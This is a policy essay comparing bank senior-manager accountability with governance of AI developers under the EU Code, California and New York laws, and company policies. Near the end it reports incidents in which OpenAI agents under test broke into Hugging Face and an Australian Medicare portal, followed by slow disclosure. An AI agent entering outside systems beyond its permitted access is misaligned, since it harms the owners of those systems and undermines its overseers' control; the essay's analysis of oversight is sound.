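Banks often respond to the complaint that AI is opaque with explanation methods such as SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots. These estimate how much each input contributed to a model's predictions, and a bank can present the result as a simple ranking, with income first and missed payments second, for example. The PRA warned that such rankings are likely to mislead, because the methods assume that a model's inputs are independent, or at least uncorrelated.

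The inputs in lending data are rarely independent of each other. Suppose nearly every borrower's credit card limit is about a quarter of their income. To measure how much income matters, a method might raise a borrower's income from £30,000 to £90,000 and leave the card limit at £7,500. Hardly any real borrowers look like this, so the model has had almost no data to learn how to score them. Its score is close to a guess, and the method uses scores like this to rank the inputs by importance.

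The PRA's slides include a test by two of its researchers, Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino. They applied four methods of ranking inputs by importance to four types of model, using data for which they knew the true order. Only five of the 16 combinations put the most important input first. For the neural network, all four methods put the 46th most important input in the top ten.

The four methods may agree because the network did rely on the 46th input, as a stand-in for more important inputs that moved with it. If so, the methods described the network fairly well, but the network had learned something misleading about borrowers. An executive looking at the chart could not tell whether this had happened or the methods had misdescribed the network.

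This weakens one of the easier ways to show reasonable steps. A chief risk officer who asks for an explanation of a model, receives a clear chart and files it looks diligent but may have learned very little. It would be better to ask whether the inputs are correlated and whether several explanation methods agree. Tests that don't depend on explanations would be better still, such as checking how often the model was wrong about particular groups of borrowers. If the bank uses the same chart to tell applicants why they were rejected, it may also be giving them the wrong reasons.

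#### Checks that come too late

Banks told the PRA that they monitored their more important models more often, but their policies mostly set no numerical limits. The PRA thought the intervals between checks were too long for AI. It said, for example, that a check every six months may not be enough for a model that recalibrates itself.

A model that changes every week goes through 26 versions between half-yearly checks. Suppose the bank retests the model only after a "material" change, which it defines as one that moves the average predicted default rate by more than 5%. If each weekly update lowers the prediction by 1% of its previous level, no update triggers a test, but after 26 weeks the prediction has fallen by 23%. The PRA recommends keeping a running total of small changes for this reason.

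It also suggests setting numerical triggers for a new validation and approving a fallback model in advance, in case the AI model deteriorates too abruptly to repair. In extreme cases the bank may need a "kill switch". An executive can make all these decisions before anything goes wrong, and an investigator can easily check later whether the executive made them.

The PRA also doubted some of the testing that banks do before launch. Developers usually hold back part of their data and test the model on it. If the whole sample is unrepresentative, the part they held back is too, and the model passes. The invented mortgage model, built on years of rising house prices, would have passed this test.

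### Answering for the controls

One view is that an executive can answer for an AI model without understanding its mechanism, because the executive's job is to control how the bank uses it. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs whose workings are only partly known, relying on trials and monitoring for side effects. The PRA's principles already make the executive responsible for the framework for managing model risk, not for each model.

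The best argument that an executive can answer for a model that is hard to explain is that the executive can limit what it does. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent settle complaints by paying refunds of up to £50, and the agent handles 5,000 complaints a day. It can refund at most £250,000 a day, however strange its reasoning. If the bank also stops the agent whenever refunds exceed £20,000 in a day, the possible loss is much smaller. An executive can set, test and defend both limits without knowing how the agent decides.

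On the second view, naming a responsible executive becomes a formality. A limit on refunds does not stop an AI agent from revealing one customer's account to another, and it is hard to set limits that prevent failures nobody has thought of. When an opaque system fails in an unexpected way, it may be impossible to establish which precaution would have prevented it. The regulator must then either excuse every executive who documented their precautions well, which makes the threat of a penalty ineffective, or blame whoever held the post, which punishes bad luck. The law firm TLT makes a milder version of this point, saying that "who is responsible?" becomes harder to answer as AI acts on people's behalf.

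I think which view is right depends on whether the bank can check a model's results soon enough to act on them. Banks can do this with card fraud models, because customers report false charges within weeks. It is harder with lending models. If a model predicts defaults within a year, the bank has to wait a year to check the prediction. If the bank updates the model weekly, it will have replaced it about 52 times by then, so it has to rely on earlier signs, such as missed first payments and sudden changes in who gets approved.

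The second view also overlooks that banks choose to use opaque models. Someone decided that the better performance was worth the loss of transparency, and an executive can be asked to justify that decision even if nobody can explain the model. The PRA told the chief risk officers that simpler techniques may be more appropriate where AI improves performance only slightly. If an AI model catches 2% more bad loans than a simple formula, but the bank can't tell when the model is about to go wrong, the formula may well be the better choice.

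### A lending model that changes every week

An invented example shows what reasonable steps might look like. A UK bank covered by the PRA's principles uses a supplier's AI model to approve personal loans. The supplier updates the model every week and won't reveal how it works. The bank receives 10,000 applications a week and approves 60% of them. About 1,000 of these applications come from people with short credit histories, and the bank normally approves 40% of those.

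The update in week 7 raises that figure to 55%. The supplier correctly tells the bank that the new version is more accurate overall, but it is worse for this group. The bank now makes 150 extra loans a week. Its overall approval rate rises only from 60% to 61.5%, too little to trigger its alarm, which is set to respond to a change of three percentage points. A half-yearly review finds the problem at the end of week 26. By then the bank has made 3,000 extra loans of £8,000 each, totalling £24 million, many of them to people who can't afford the repayments.

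The bank may have broken the FCA's rules on checking that borrowers can afford their loans. If it did, a senior manager could face a case, and the argument would be about whether that manager took reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

That argument hardly depends on how the model works. The executives' difficulty is that nobody had asked for a separate count of approvals for people with short histories. With that count, the bank would have expected about 400 approvals in week 7, give or take 15 or so by chance, and seen 550. A junior analyst could have spotted the difference on the first Monday.

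The following records would help a senior manager show reasonable steps:

- **The inventory entry**, with the model's owner, its tier and the reason for that tier.
- **The original decision to use the model**, including a comparison with a simpler one and a frank note of what the bank could not explain.
- **The supplier contract and the bank's own checks on the supplier.** The contract should give the bank notice of each update and the right to delay it.
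- **A log of versions**, with the date of each update, the tests the bank ran on it and the name of the person who let it go live.
- **A running total of changes** since the last full validation, and the level at which the bank must validate again.
- **Weekly results for different groups of borrowers**, with numerical limits and a note of what staff did when the model exceeded one.
- **The latest test of the fallback model**, showing how long the bank took to switch to it.
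- **The executive's own questions**, the answers, and any occasion on which the executive refused or stopped something.

If the chief risk officer was responsible for the MRM framework, they would be the most likely of the three to be blamed for the missing count and the half-yearly interval, particularly as the PRA had warned chief risk officers about that interval in 2025. The head of operations would have to explain the contract. The head of lending might be asked why nobody in the business noticed 150 unusual loans a week. The bank could leave less to argue about by writing down, before it bought the model, which of the three could stop an update.

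A bank could produce most of these records without controlling anything, so a supervisor would have to test them, ideally starting with the version log. If the bank accepted all 52 updates in a year, each within an hour of receiving it, its approval was probably automatic. The supervisor could also rerun an old version on past applications and check whether the results match those in the log. This takes some work, but it doesn't require anyone to explain the model.

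The supplier may refuse to give the bank notice of updates or to let it delay them. Carlos Abarca was fined over a supplier's assurances that he had not tested, and an executive in this position might be unable to test such assurances in time. The bank could still monitor results after each update and switch to its fallback. If the supplier won't allow even that, the reasonable step is to buy a different model.

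## Who is answerable inside AI developers today

When a bank buys an AI model whose workings are secret, the people who know most about it work for the supplier, or for the AI developer that trained the underlying model. A bank supervisor can question the bank's executives about the model but usually has no such power over the developer's executives. The laws that apply to AI developers are newer, and they differ. The EU describes roles much like those in a bank, California and New York let each developer choose its own arrangement, and China asks developers to name a person on a form. None of these laws has anything like the UK's reasonable-steps test for senior managers.

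### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to help companies comply. Its Safety and Security chapter contains a commitment on who inside the company is responsible for that risk.

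A company that signs agrees to define four responsibilities and allocate them across its board, executives, operational teams and any auditors. It may design its own arrangement, but it is presumed to comply if it follows a standard pattern, which closely resembles a bank's:

| Responsibility | Who holds it at the AI developer | Closest counterpart in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, or another suitable independent body | The board risk committee |
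| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, with managers below them | Heads of business lines, and model owners |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | The chief risk officer and the validators |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, who reports to the board or independent body | Internal audit |

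British banks complained that the PRA's draft principles mixed up the roles of people who take risks and people who check those risks. The Code separates these roles. The head of research manages the risk that research creates, while the executive who monitors how that risk is managed and carries out risk assessments must not also be responsible for research or products. Otherwise, an executive could have to judge whether a model is safe while under pressure to launch it.

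Unlike the PRA's principles, the Code puts no single executive in overall charge of the risk. The executives who run the business own it, and the chief risk officer supports and monitors them. If they fail to stop a dangerous model, the head of research can blame weak monitoring and the chief risk officer can blame the owner of the risk. The board committee that oversees both would have to settle the dispute.

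In smaller companies, one board member may take on most of the oversight, and the board can review risk management periodically if there is no internal audit department.

The people with these responsibilities must also have adequate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Safety staff need computing power because they have to run a model many times to test it, and they may be competing for chips with the researchers building the next model. A safety executive without chips, like a bank validator without data, cannot test a model properly.

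The company must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. The public may see only a summary. The Code refers to posts and committees, so a company can comply without publishing anyone's name. No regulator vets the people who fill the posts.

The Code also lets the company decide who approves the framework and each model's safety report. The EU's banking rules are stricter on this point, since they require both the management body and senior management to approve and understand a bank's rating systems.

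### Who has signed, and what the Commission can do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller companies, and the safety chapter probably does not apply to them because it covers only the most advanced models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January 2026, according to Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

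The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does. Meta therefore has to manage systemic risk but has not committed to putting a particular kind of executive in charge of it.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As with the PRA's principles for banks, departing from the Code is not itself a breach, so the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in a duty under the AI Act. A muddled division of responsibility could help to explain that failure, but the Act lets the Commission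 fine the company for it, not the head of research.

### California's vetoed bill

California came closer than the EU to making an executive answerable. Its legislature considered *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The June 2024 draft required a developer to designate senior staff to ensure that employees and contractors followed its safety protocol. It also required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying.

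Perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so the bill's perjury clause did not cover honest mistakes. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, some critics claimed that developers could go to jail for mistakes in their safety documents, and the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted a version of this exaggerated claim. The draft also asked for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which it defined as less than practical certainty. But the critics had a point about incentives, because an executive who has to swear to a judgement about an unpredictable technology may well spend more time with lawyers than with engineers, as some British bankers are said to do.

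The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August 2024, would have required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General, though no longer under oath. The developer would have had to describe in the statement how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the documents the officer had read, the tests that supported the statement and any outside parties the company had relied on.

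Requiring executives to list the checks behind a signature is a good answer to the problem in the TSB case, where Carlos Abarca vouched for a supplier's letter without testing what was in it. A signature alone doesn't show whether the signer checked anything, but an executive who had to list the checks would notice if there were none, and so would an investigator.

The bill also dealt with executives who have a title but no power. From 2026, an outside auditor would have examined each developer's controls every year, including how it designated and "empowered" the senior staff responsible for compliance. Neither the PRA's principles nor the EU's Code includes an annual outside check on this point.

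The main penalties would still have fallen on the developer. For the most serious violations, such as those that caused death or threatened public safety, they could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

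Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections, CIO Dive reported, was that it did not cover smaller developers. The law that replaced the bill omitted the requirement to designate senior staff, although that objection has no bearing on whether large developers should do so.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including "internal governance practices" to ensure that the company does what it has promised. The law does not specify those practices, so a developer could appoint a safety executive with a veto over releases or describe a committee that meets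 occasionally.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to designate senior compliance personnel, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced that requirement with California's wording on internal governance. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to give the state the names of a first, second and third point of contact, who are responsible for receiving the government's questions. The contacts need no authority over the models, so a developer could name three junior lawyers. The state will publish a list of developers but not their contacts.

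California's law does more to keep executives informed. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can anonymously report a danger or a violation through an internal process. The company must share each report with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses, at least once a quarter. The UK's parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance. An AI developer's director who has received an employee's warning can't credibly claim ignorance, though the law sets no penalty for a director who reads the warning and does nothing.

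Both states also make it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. This gives voluntary arrangements some legal force. If a company's framework requires a safety officer to approve each release, and the company releases a model without that approval, the state can seek a penalty. But a developer can avoid such penalties by promising less in its framework. It can also change the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

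The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million. If a thousandth of any fine came out of an executive's pay, as in the earlier example of a weak bank model, the executive would lose $1,000 under California's maximum and $600,000 under the EU's.

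New York may later require more of AI developers. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will administer the RAISE Act and can write rules, as the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. The department already requires financial companies to file an annual cybersecurity statement signed by their top executive and their chief information security officer. The new office can consider further reporting requirements for AI developers, but it is uncertain whether it could require an executive's signature.

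A developer can use one framework for several of these laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU's Code and also on SB 53, and has a section on defining responsibilities. A developer that signed the Code already has to allocate the four roles, so it could describe them in its Californian framework. If it didn't follow that description, it could face a penalty in California as well.

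### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

Congress has not settled the matter either. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would create a new officer in government rather than inside developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and license outside organisations to verify developers' work.

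The bill would also give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. A requirement for a responsible executive might fit among them.

### China's filing form

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies whose services can sway public opinion to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Measures adopted in 2023 extended the duty to generative AI services such as chatbots. The 2022 rules make the company responsible for the security of its algorithms and require it to employ suitable staff. The filing system requires the company to name a person responsible for algorithm security and prove that this person works there.

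So the Chinese regulator has a person's name on file, while neither American state requires one except for correspondence. But the public lists of filed algorithms omit that person, and the fines in the 2022 rules apply to the provider. Other Chinese laws do penalize individuals. Under the 2021 data protection law, the people directly responsible for a serious violation can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and temporarily banned from senior posts. That law covers the misuse of personal data, so it would not apply to every dangerous model.

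### What developers have set up themselves

The developers' policies define who decides on a release more specifically than the American laws do. The descriptions below come from policies the companies published in 2025, which each company can change.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post it created in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, this officer and the chief executive decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for the company to proceed. Before proceeding, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, but neither had to approve the decision. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer, who had to tell the board promptly about the most dangerous ones.

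Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, had taken on the post. Someone this senior can probably get a release delayed. But a chief science officer is close to the research that creates the risk, so Kaplan fits the EU Code's description of an owner better than that of an independent monitor.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. This gives OpenAI's directors more explicit power over a release than Anthropic's policy gave its directors.

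Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company prepares a "safety case", a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must judge the case adequate before general release. The company has several such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder. Outsiders may not know which body approved a particular model or whether any of its members objected.

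xAI planned to assign "risk owners" to areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The role resembles that of a model owner at a bank, though the company did not publish the owners' names or make clear who could overrule them.

An employer can dismiss any of these people or cut their pay, though this may be hard to do to a founder. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Shareholders can also sue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company are all incorporated in Delaware, where a court held in 2023 that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. But shareholders would have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that someone failed to take reasonable steps.

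The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who answers inside the company | Is the holder public? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Executives for ownership and monitoring, a board committee for oversight | Not necessarily | Named roles and a committee |
| SB 53 | Whoever the developer chooses | Only if the developer says so | The company alone |
| RAISE Act | Whoever the developer chooses, plus three contacts for questions | No | The company alone |
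| China's filing system | The person responsible for algorithm security | No | A named person, known to the regulator |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Named roles |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a committee | Yes, unless the chief executive delegates | A named role |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Partly | A committee |
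| xAI | Risk owners for each area | No | Named roles |

### A dismissed warning at an AI developer

The invented mortgage case has an equivalent at AI developers. Suppose a safety tester at a large developer finds that a new model can guide an untrained person through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The research team closes the finding as low priority, and the company releases the model. The head of safety never saw the finding, although it should have gone to them under the company's published framework.

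If the company had signed the EU's Code and followed its standard pattern, the head of research would own the risk and the head of safety would be responsible for monitoring how research staff handled findings. The Commission could demand the records, have the model recalled and fine the company if it had breached the AI Act. The Commission could also question how both executives had done their jobs, but could not penalise either under the Act.

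California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million because the company broke its own framework, without having to prove that the model had harmed anyone. The tester could also have reported the problem anonymously. But the company only has to pass such reports to its officers and directors once a quarter, so they might learn of the danger almost three months after the report, when the model was already in use. New York could seek a similar penalty from January 2027, though the state would have someone to contact without knowing who had been in charge.

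Under SB 1047, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had 30 days after a model's release to sign a statement describing the checks behind it. If those checks had left out the findings that the research team closed, the Attorney General could have seen the omission in the statement and asked why nobody had reviewed those findings.

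## What bank-style accountability would need at an AI developer

No Western regulator can hold an AI developer's executives to account for a model in the way that the PRA can hold senior bankers to account. Some writers want AI executives to be personally liable, but copying the UK's arrangement would also require things that banks have had for decades, such as licences, supervisors who know the business and agreed ways of measuring risk.

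### The argument over personal liability

The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that liability for the most dangerous AI systems should extend to executives as well as companies. Fault is hard to trace because nobody fully understands the systems and many parties may help build one. Lawsuits take years and would probably end in fines that are "inconsequential to these companies". California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation fits that description.

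This kind of liability can be harsher than Britain's SMCR, which excuses executives who took reasonable steps. The best argument for applying the SMCR's approach to AI developers is that only a few people at a developer can delay a release, and a fine on the company costs them very little. Putting executives' responsibilities in writing would also make it easier to trace who was at fault.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes the best case for pursuing the company instead of an individual. Often no one intends or foresees what an AI agent will do, and thousands of people may have contributed to the system. Corporate liability would let a court judge the company as a whole, without having to find one person at fault.

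That is a strong objection to criminal charges that depend on intent, but a weaker one to a reasonable-steps test. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca of TSB without showing that he intended or foresaw the failure. But the PRA could compare him with other executives who manage suppliers. AI developers have few settled practices for such a comparison, so a regulator might invent the standard after the event. It might also make a scapegoat of the head of safety, who may have the least say over launch dates.

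### Which parts of the UK arrangement exist

The UK regime has at least seven supports in banking. Some of them already exist in part for AI developers.

| Support | What exists for AI developers | Could it be created? |
|---|---|---|
| A licence that a regulator can withdraw | None in the UK, EU or US, though governments can block or recall some models | Yes, by law |
| Power to approve or ban individuals | None in the EU's Code of Practice or the Californian and New York laws | Yes, but a ban may stop at the border |
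| Supervisors with inside access | The EU can demand information and access to models | Yes, if governments can hire the staff |
| An inventory of models | Companies' own records | Yes, fairly easily |
| Independent validators | Some government institutes and private testers | Yes, but slowly |
| An agreed limit on risk | Thresholds that each developer sets for itself | Only for minor failures; catastrophic risk has no clear equivalent |
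| Conduct rules that define a breach | Duties on companies, including to follow their own frameworks | Yes, most easily for honesty and reporting |

A UK bank cannot operate without permission, so it has a strong reason to cooperate with its supervisor. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants national regulators to license developers whose models exceed certain levels of computing power and general ability. The United States already has a rough substitute for licensing. According to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". This gives the government a lot of power over a company but is a poor basis for personal accountability, because an executive can't take reasonable steps to meet criteria that nobody has published.

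The UK's rules for AI developers lag behind its rules for banks. Ritchie explains in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the government leaves AI to the regulators of the sectors that use it and relies on voluntary commitments from developers. Ritchie proposes enforcing the commitments that most frontier companies made at Seoul, including one to test models before deployment. Breaking those commitments could then count as a breach by the company, and a reasonable-steps test requires such a breach before an individual can be held responsible.

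Inside access would be useful even before a regulator had any standards to enforce. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, may be to help society reduce its uncertainty about the risks. It counts only five to ten frontier firms in the United States. If each had four accountable executives, a supervisor would need to know 20 to 40 people, whereas the firms the PRA regulates have thousands of senior management roles.

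An inventory would have to include unreleased models and the agents that staff are still testing. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American technology company, in July 2026, OpenAI searched records of earlier training and testing for other incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that the review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. A list of which agents could reach the internet, and with what safeguards, would have shown the reviewers where to look first, though OpenAI would still have needed the review.

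Validators are harder to create because they need both people and methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation vague about the measurement methods, thresholds and assessment bodies "on which everything else depends". Most of these do not yet exist. The Australian Computer Society has similarly asked its own government where the qualified testers are in its plans.

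The biggest gap is the lack of an agreed limit on risk. A bank that expects 2% of 10,000 loans to default can see a year later whether the number was nearer 200 or 300. A developer that claims each release has less than a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe would need about 300 releases without one to be 95% confident of that. At ten releases a year, that would take 30 years, and results from the early models would be weak evidence about the later ones. A developer's board can still set limits on things that happen more often. For instance, it could cap the number of unresolved safety findings and forbid agents under test from entering outside systems without permission.

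Conduct rules can be introduced before the measurement of model risk improves. Experts who disagree about how dangerous a model is can usually still agree on whether someone hid a test result or misled a regulator.

### Where developers differ from banks

When a bank fails, its shareholders lose their money first, and insurance protects many of its depositors. But an AI model can harm people who have never used it or dealt with its developer. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites a legal principle that fits such cases, under which someone who exposes others to far more risk than those others impose in return should be liable without proof of fault. Shareholders also have more reason to take bonuses back from an executive who lost their money than to punish one who harmed strangers, so outside penalties are more useful at a developer than at a bank.

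The harm may also be rare and enormous. A fine or a ban after a catastrophe compensates nobody, and an executive who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will hardly worry about the penalty. A regulator can create a better incentive by penalising the smaller failures that come first.

Suppose a precaution halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the executive would certainly lose £3 million after one. On average, the precaution saves the executive £1,500 a year. Suppose it also halves the yearly chance of a minor breach, from one in five to one in ten, and the regulator penalises half of these breaches at a cost to the executive of £200,000. That saves another £10,000 a year on average. Most of the executive's financial incentive to take the precaution therefore comes from the minor penalty, although it is a fifteenth of the loss after a catastrophe.

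Few people know how to train or test the most advanced models, which makes it hard for a regulator to judge what a reasonable head of safety would have done. Perhaps only a couple of dozen people have held such a post, and many of them work for competitors. A ban would also take a scarce expert out of the field, possibly one who was trying to make the models safer.

A banned expert might go abroad, since a UK ban does not stop anyone from training models in California. A country can require a foreign developer to appoint an accountable executive before selling there, but the company might choose a local manager with no influence over training. The regulator would have to check who actually made the decisions, as the PRA can when a bank's statement of responsibilities leaves something out. For American developers, a US regime would be far more effective than a foreign one.

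### The Online Safety Act

The UK has extended personal liability from finance to technology companies, though for a narrow set of failures. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can send an online service an information notice and require it to name a senior manager who has a significant role in managing the company's compliance with the Act or in making decisions about it. If the company then fails to comply with the notice, a named manager who did not take "all reasonable steps" to prevent that failure commits an offence. Managers who did not know they had been named have a defence. These provisions came into force in January 2024.

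Global Partners Digital (2023), a digital policy organisation, explained in a briefing on the bill that a manager could be fined if the company failed to provide the information. Deliberately falsifying or destroying it carried a maximum penalty of two years in prison. Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers, called this a "highly unusual" form of individual criminal liability.

Parliament also added a broader offence about children's safety. The law firm RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* describes it as covering officers whose consent, connivance or neglect leads the company to defy a formal decision by Ofcom. Because the company gets a specific order first, an officer can't easily argue that the duty was unclear. An AI regulator could likewise order a developer to fix a particular safeguard and hold an executive liable only if the company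 ignored the order.

Ofcom's fines for ignoring information notices have gone to companies. It fined a file-sharing service £20,000 in December 2025, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley, and announced a £30,000 fine for a pornography provider in September (Ofcom, 2026). The larger platforms have instead challenged the demands in court, and Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that three of them lost.

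By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, worth more than £7 million in total, but only two providers had paid, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026). Those two paid £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the providers in these early cases are small and based overseas, and Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay. The letter covers fines on providers, not prosecutions of individuals, so it does not show whether any manager has been prosecuted for the offences.

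The Act shows that Parliament was willing to apply a reasonable-steps test outside finance, but it is weaker evidence that the test works there. Unlike the SMCR, it requires a company to name the manager only when Ofcom asks, and by then something may already have gone wrong. But it starts with a sensible target, because a failure to answer a regulator's questions is fairly easy to prove.

### Four draft statements

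A developer could begin with four short statements of responsibilities. The ones below are invented, including the deadlines.

- The chief executive makes the final decision to release a model, or to keep training it after a serious warning. The chief executive also gives safety staff enough people and computing power, and ensures that the company tells affected organisations and governments about a serious incident within three days of finding it, even if some facts are missing.
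- The head of training controls what every unreleased model or agent can reach, including the internet, whether staff are training it or testing it. The head of training keeps the inventory of these systems and ensures that someone can stop an agent that exceeds its limits.
- The head of safety evaluation decides what tests a model must pass and ensures that staff check the records of agents' behaviour promptly. This person reports serious findings to the chief executive and the board safety chair within a day, and no one else may close such a finding.
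- The board safety chair ensures that the board's safety committee sees every serious finding, has outsiders retest a sample of closed ones, and asks for an explanation when the company reports an incident late.

The head of training's statement also covers testing because agents can do damage during tests. If it didn't, the heads of training and safety evaluation could each say that the other was in charge of the agent when the damage happened. The chief executive may delegate notifying governments, but would still have to check that somebody was doing it.

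### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Staff had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

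Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained this in public. He apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October after the chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Kwon is a senior executive and answered at some length, but OpenAI chose him, whereas under a senior managers regime the regulator would have decided whom to question.

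The head of training would have had to explain the breach itself, including why an agent with reduced safeguards could reach government websites and who had approved that. Whether the head of training was at fault would depend partly on what the company already knew. OpenAI told the inquiry it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If that review found similar incidents from before June, the head of training should have expected another one. Fault would be harder to prove without such incidents.

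It then took OpenAI up to 54 days to find out what its agent had done, and the head of safety evaluation would have had to explain why. The company says it discovered the breach while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). This suggests that routine monitoring had not detected it. The head of safety evaluation might reply that there had been too many records to check, but would then have to show that they had asked for more staff or computing power. If the chief executive had refused that request, the chief executive would have to answer for the delay.

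The next 29 days are the hardest to defend, because by then OpenAI knew about the breach. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. Dave Orr, the head of safeguards at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, said his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but a regulator would use this sort of comparison to decide what was reasonable.

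Under the draft statements, the chief executive would answer for this delay. An investigator would ask when Altman learned of the breach and whether he knew about it when he met Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, in September. If nobody had told him, the head of safety evaluation would have to explain why. The board safety chair would have to say whether the committee heard about the breach in August and, if so, whether anyone asked if the Australians knew.

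OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. Services Australia did not read the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. But OpenAI could have shortened the rest of the delay too by contacting the government directly, as Kwon more or less conceded when he spoke of using "all the right channels".

It is less clear whether anyone would be penalised, because the UK's duty of responsibility applies only if the company has broken a legal requirement, and it is uncertain whether OpenAI did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the company "will face legal consequences" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says*). In November a journalist asked him whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. Under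 a binding three-day deadline, the breach would be clear, and the dispute would be about what each executive had done to meet the deadline.

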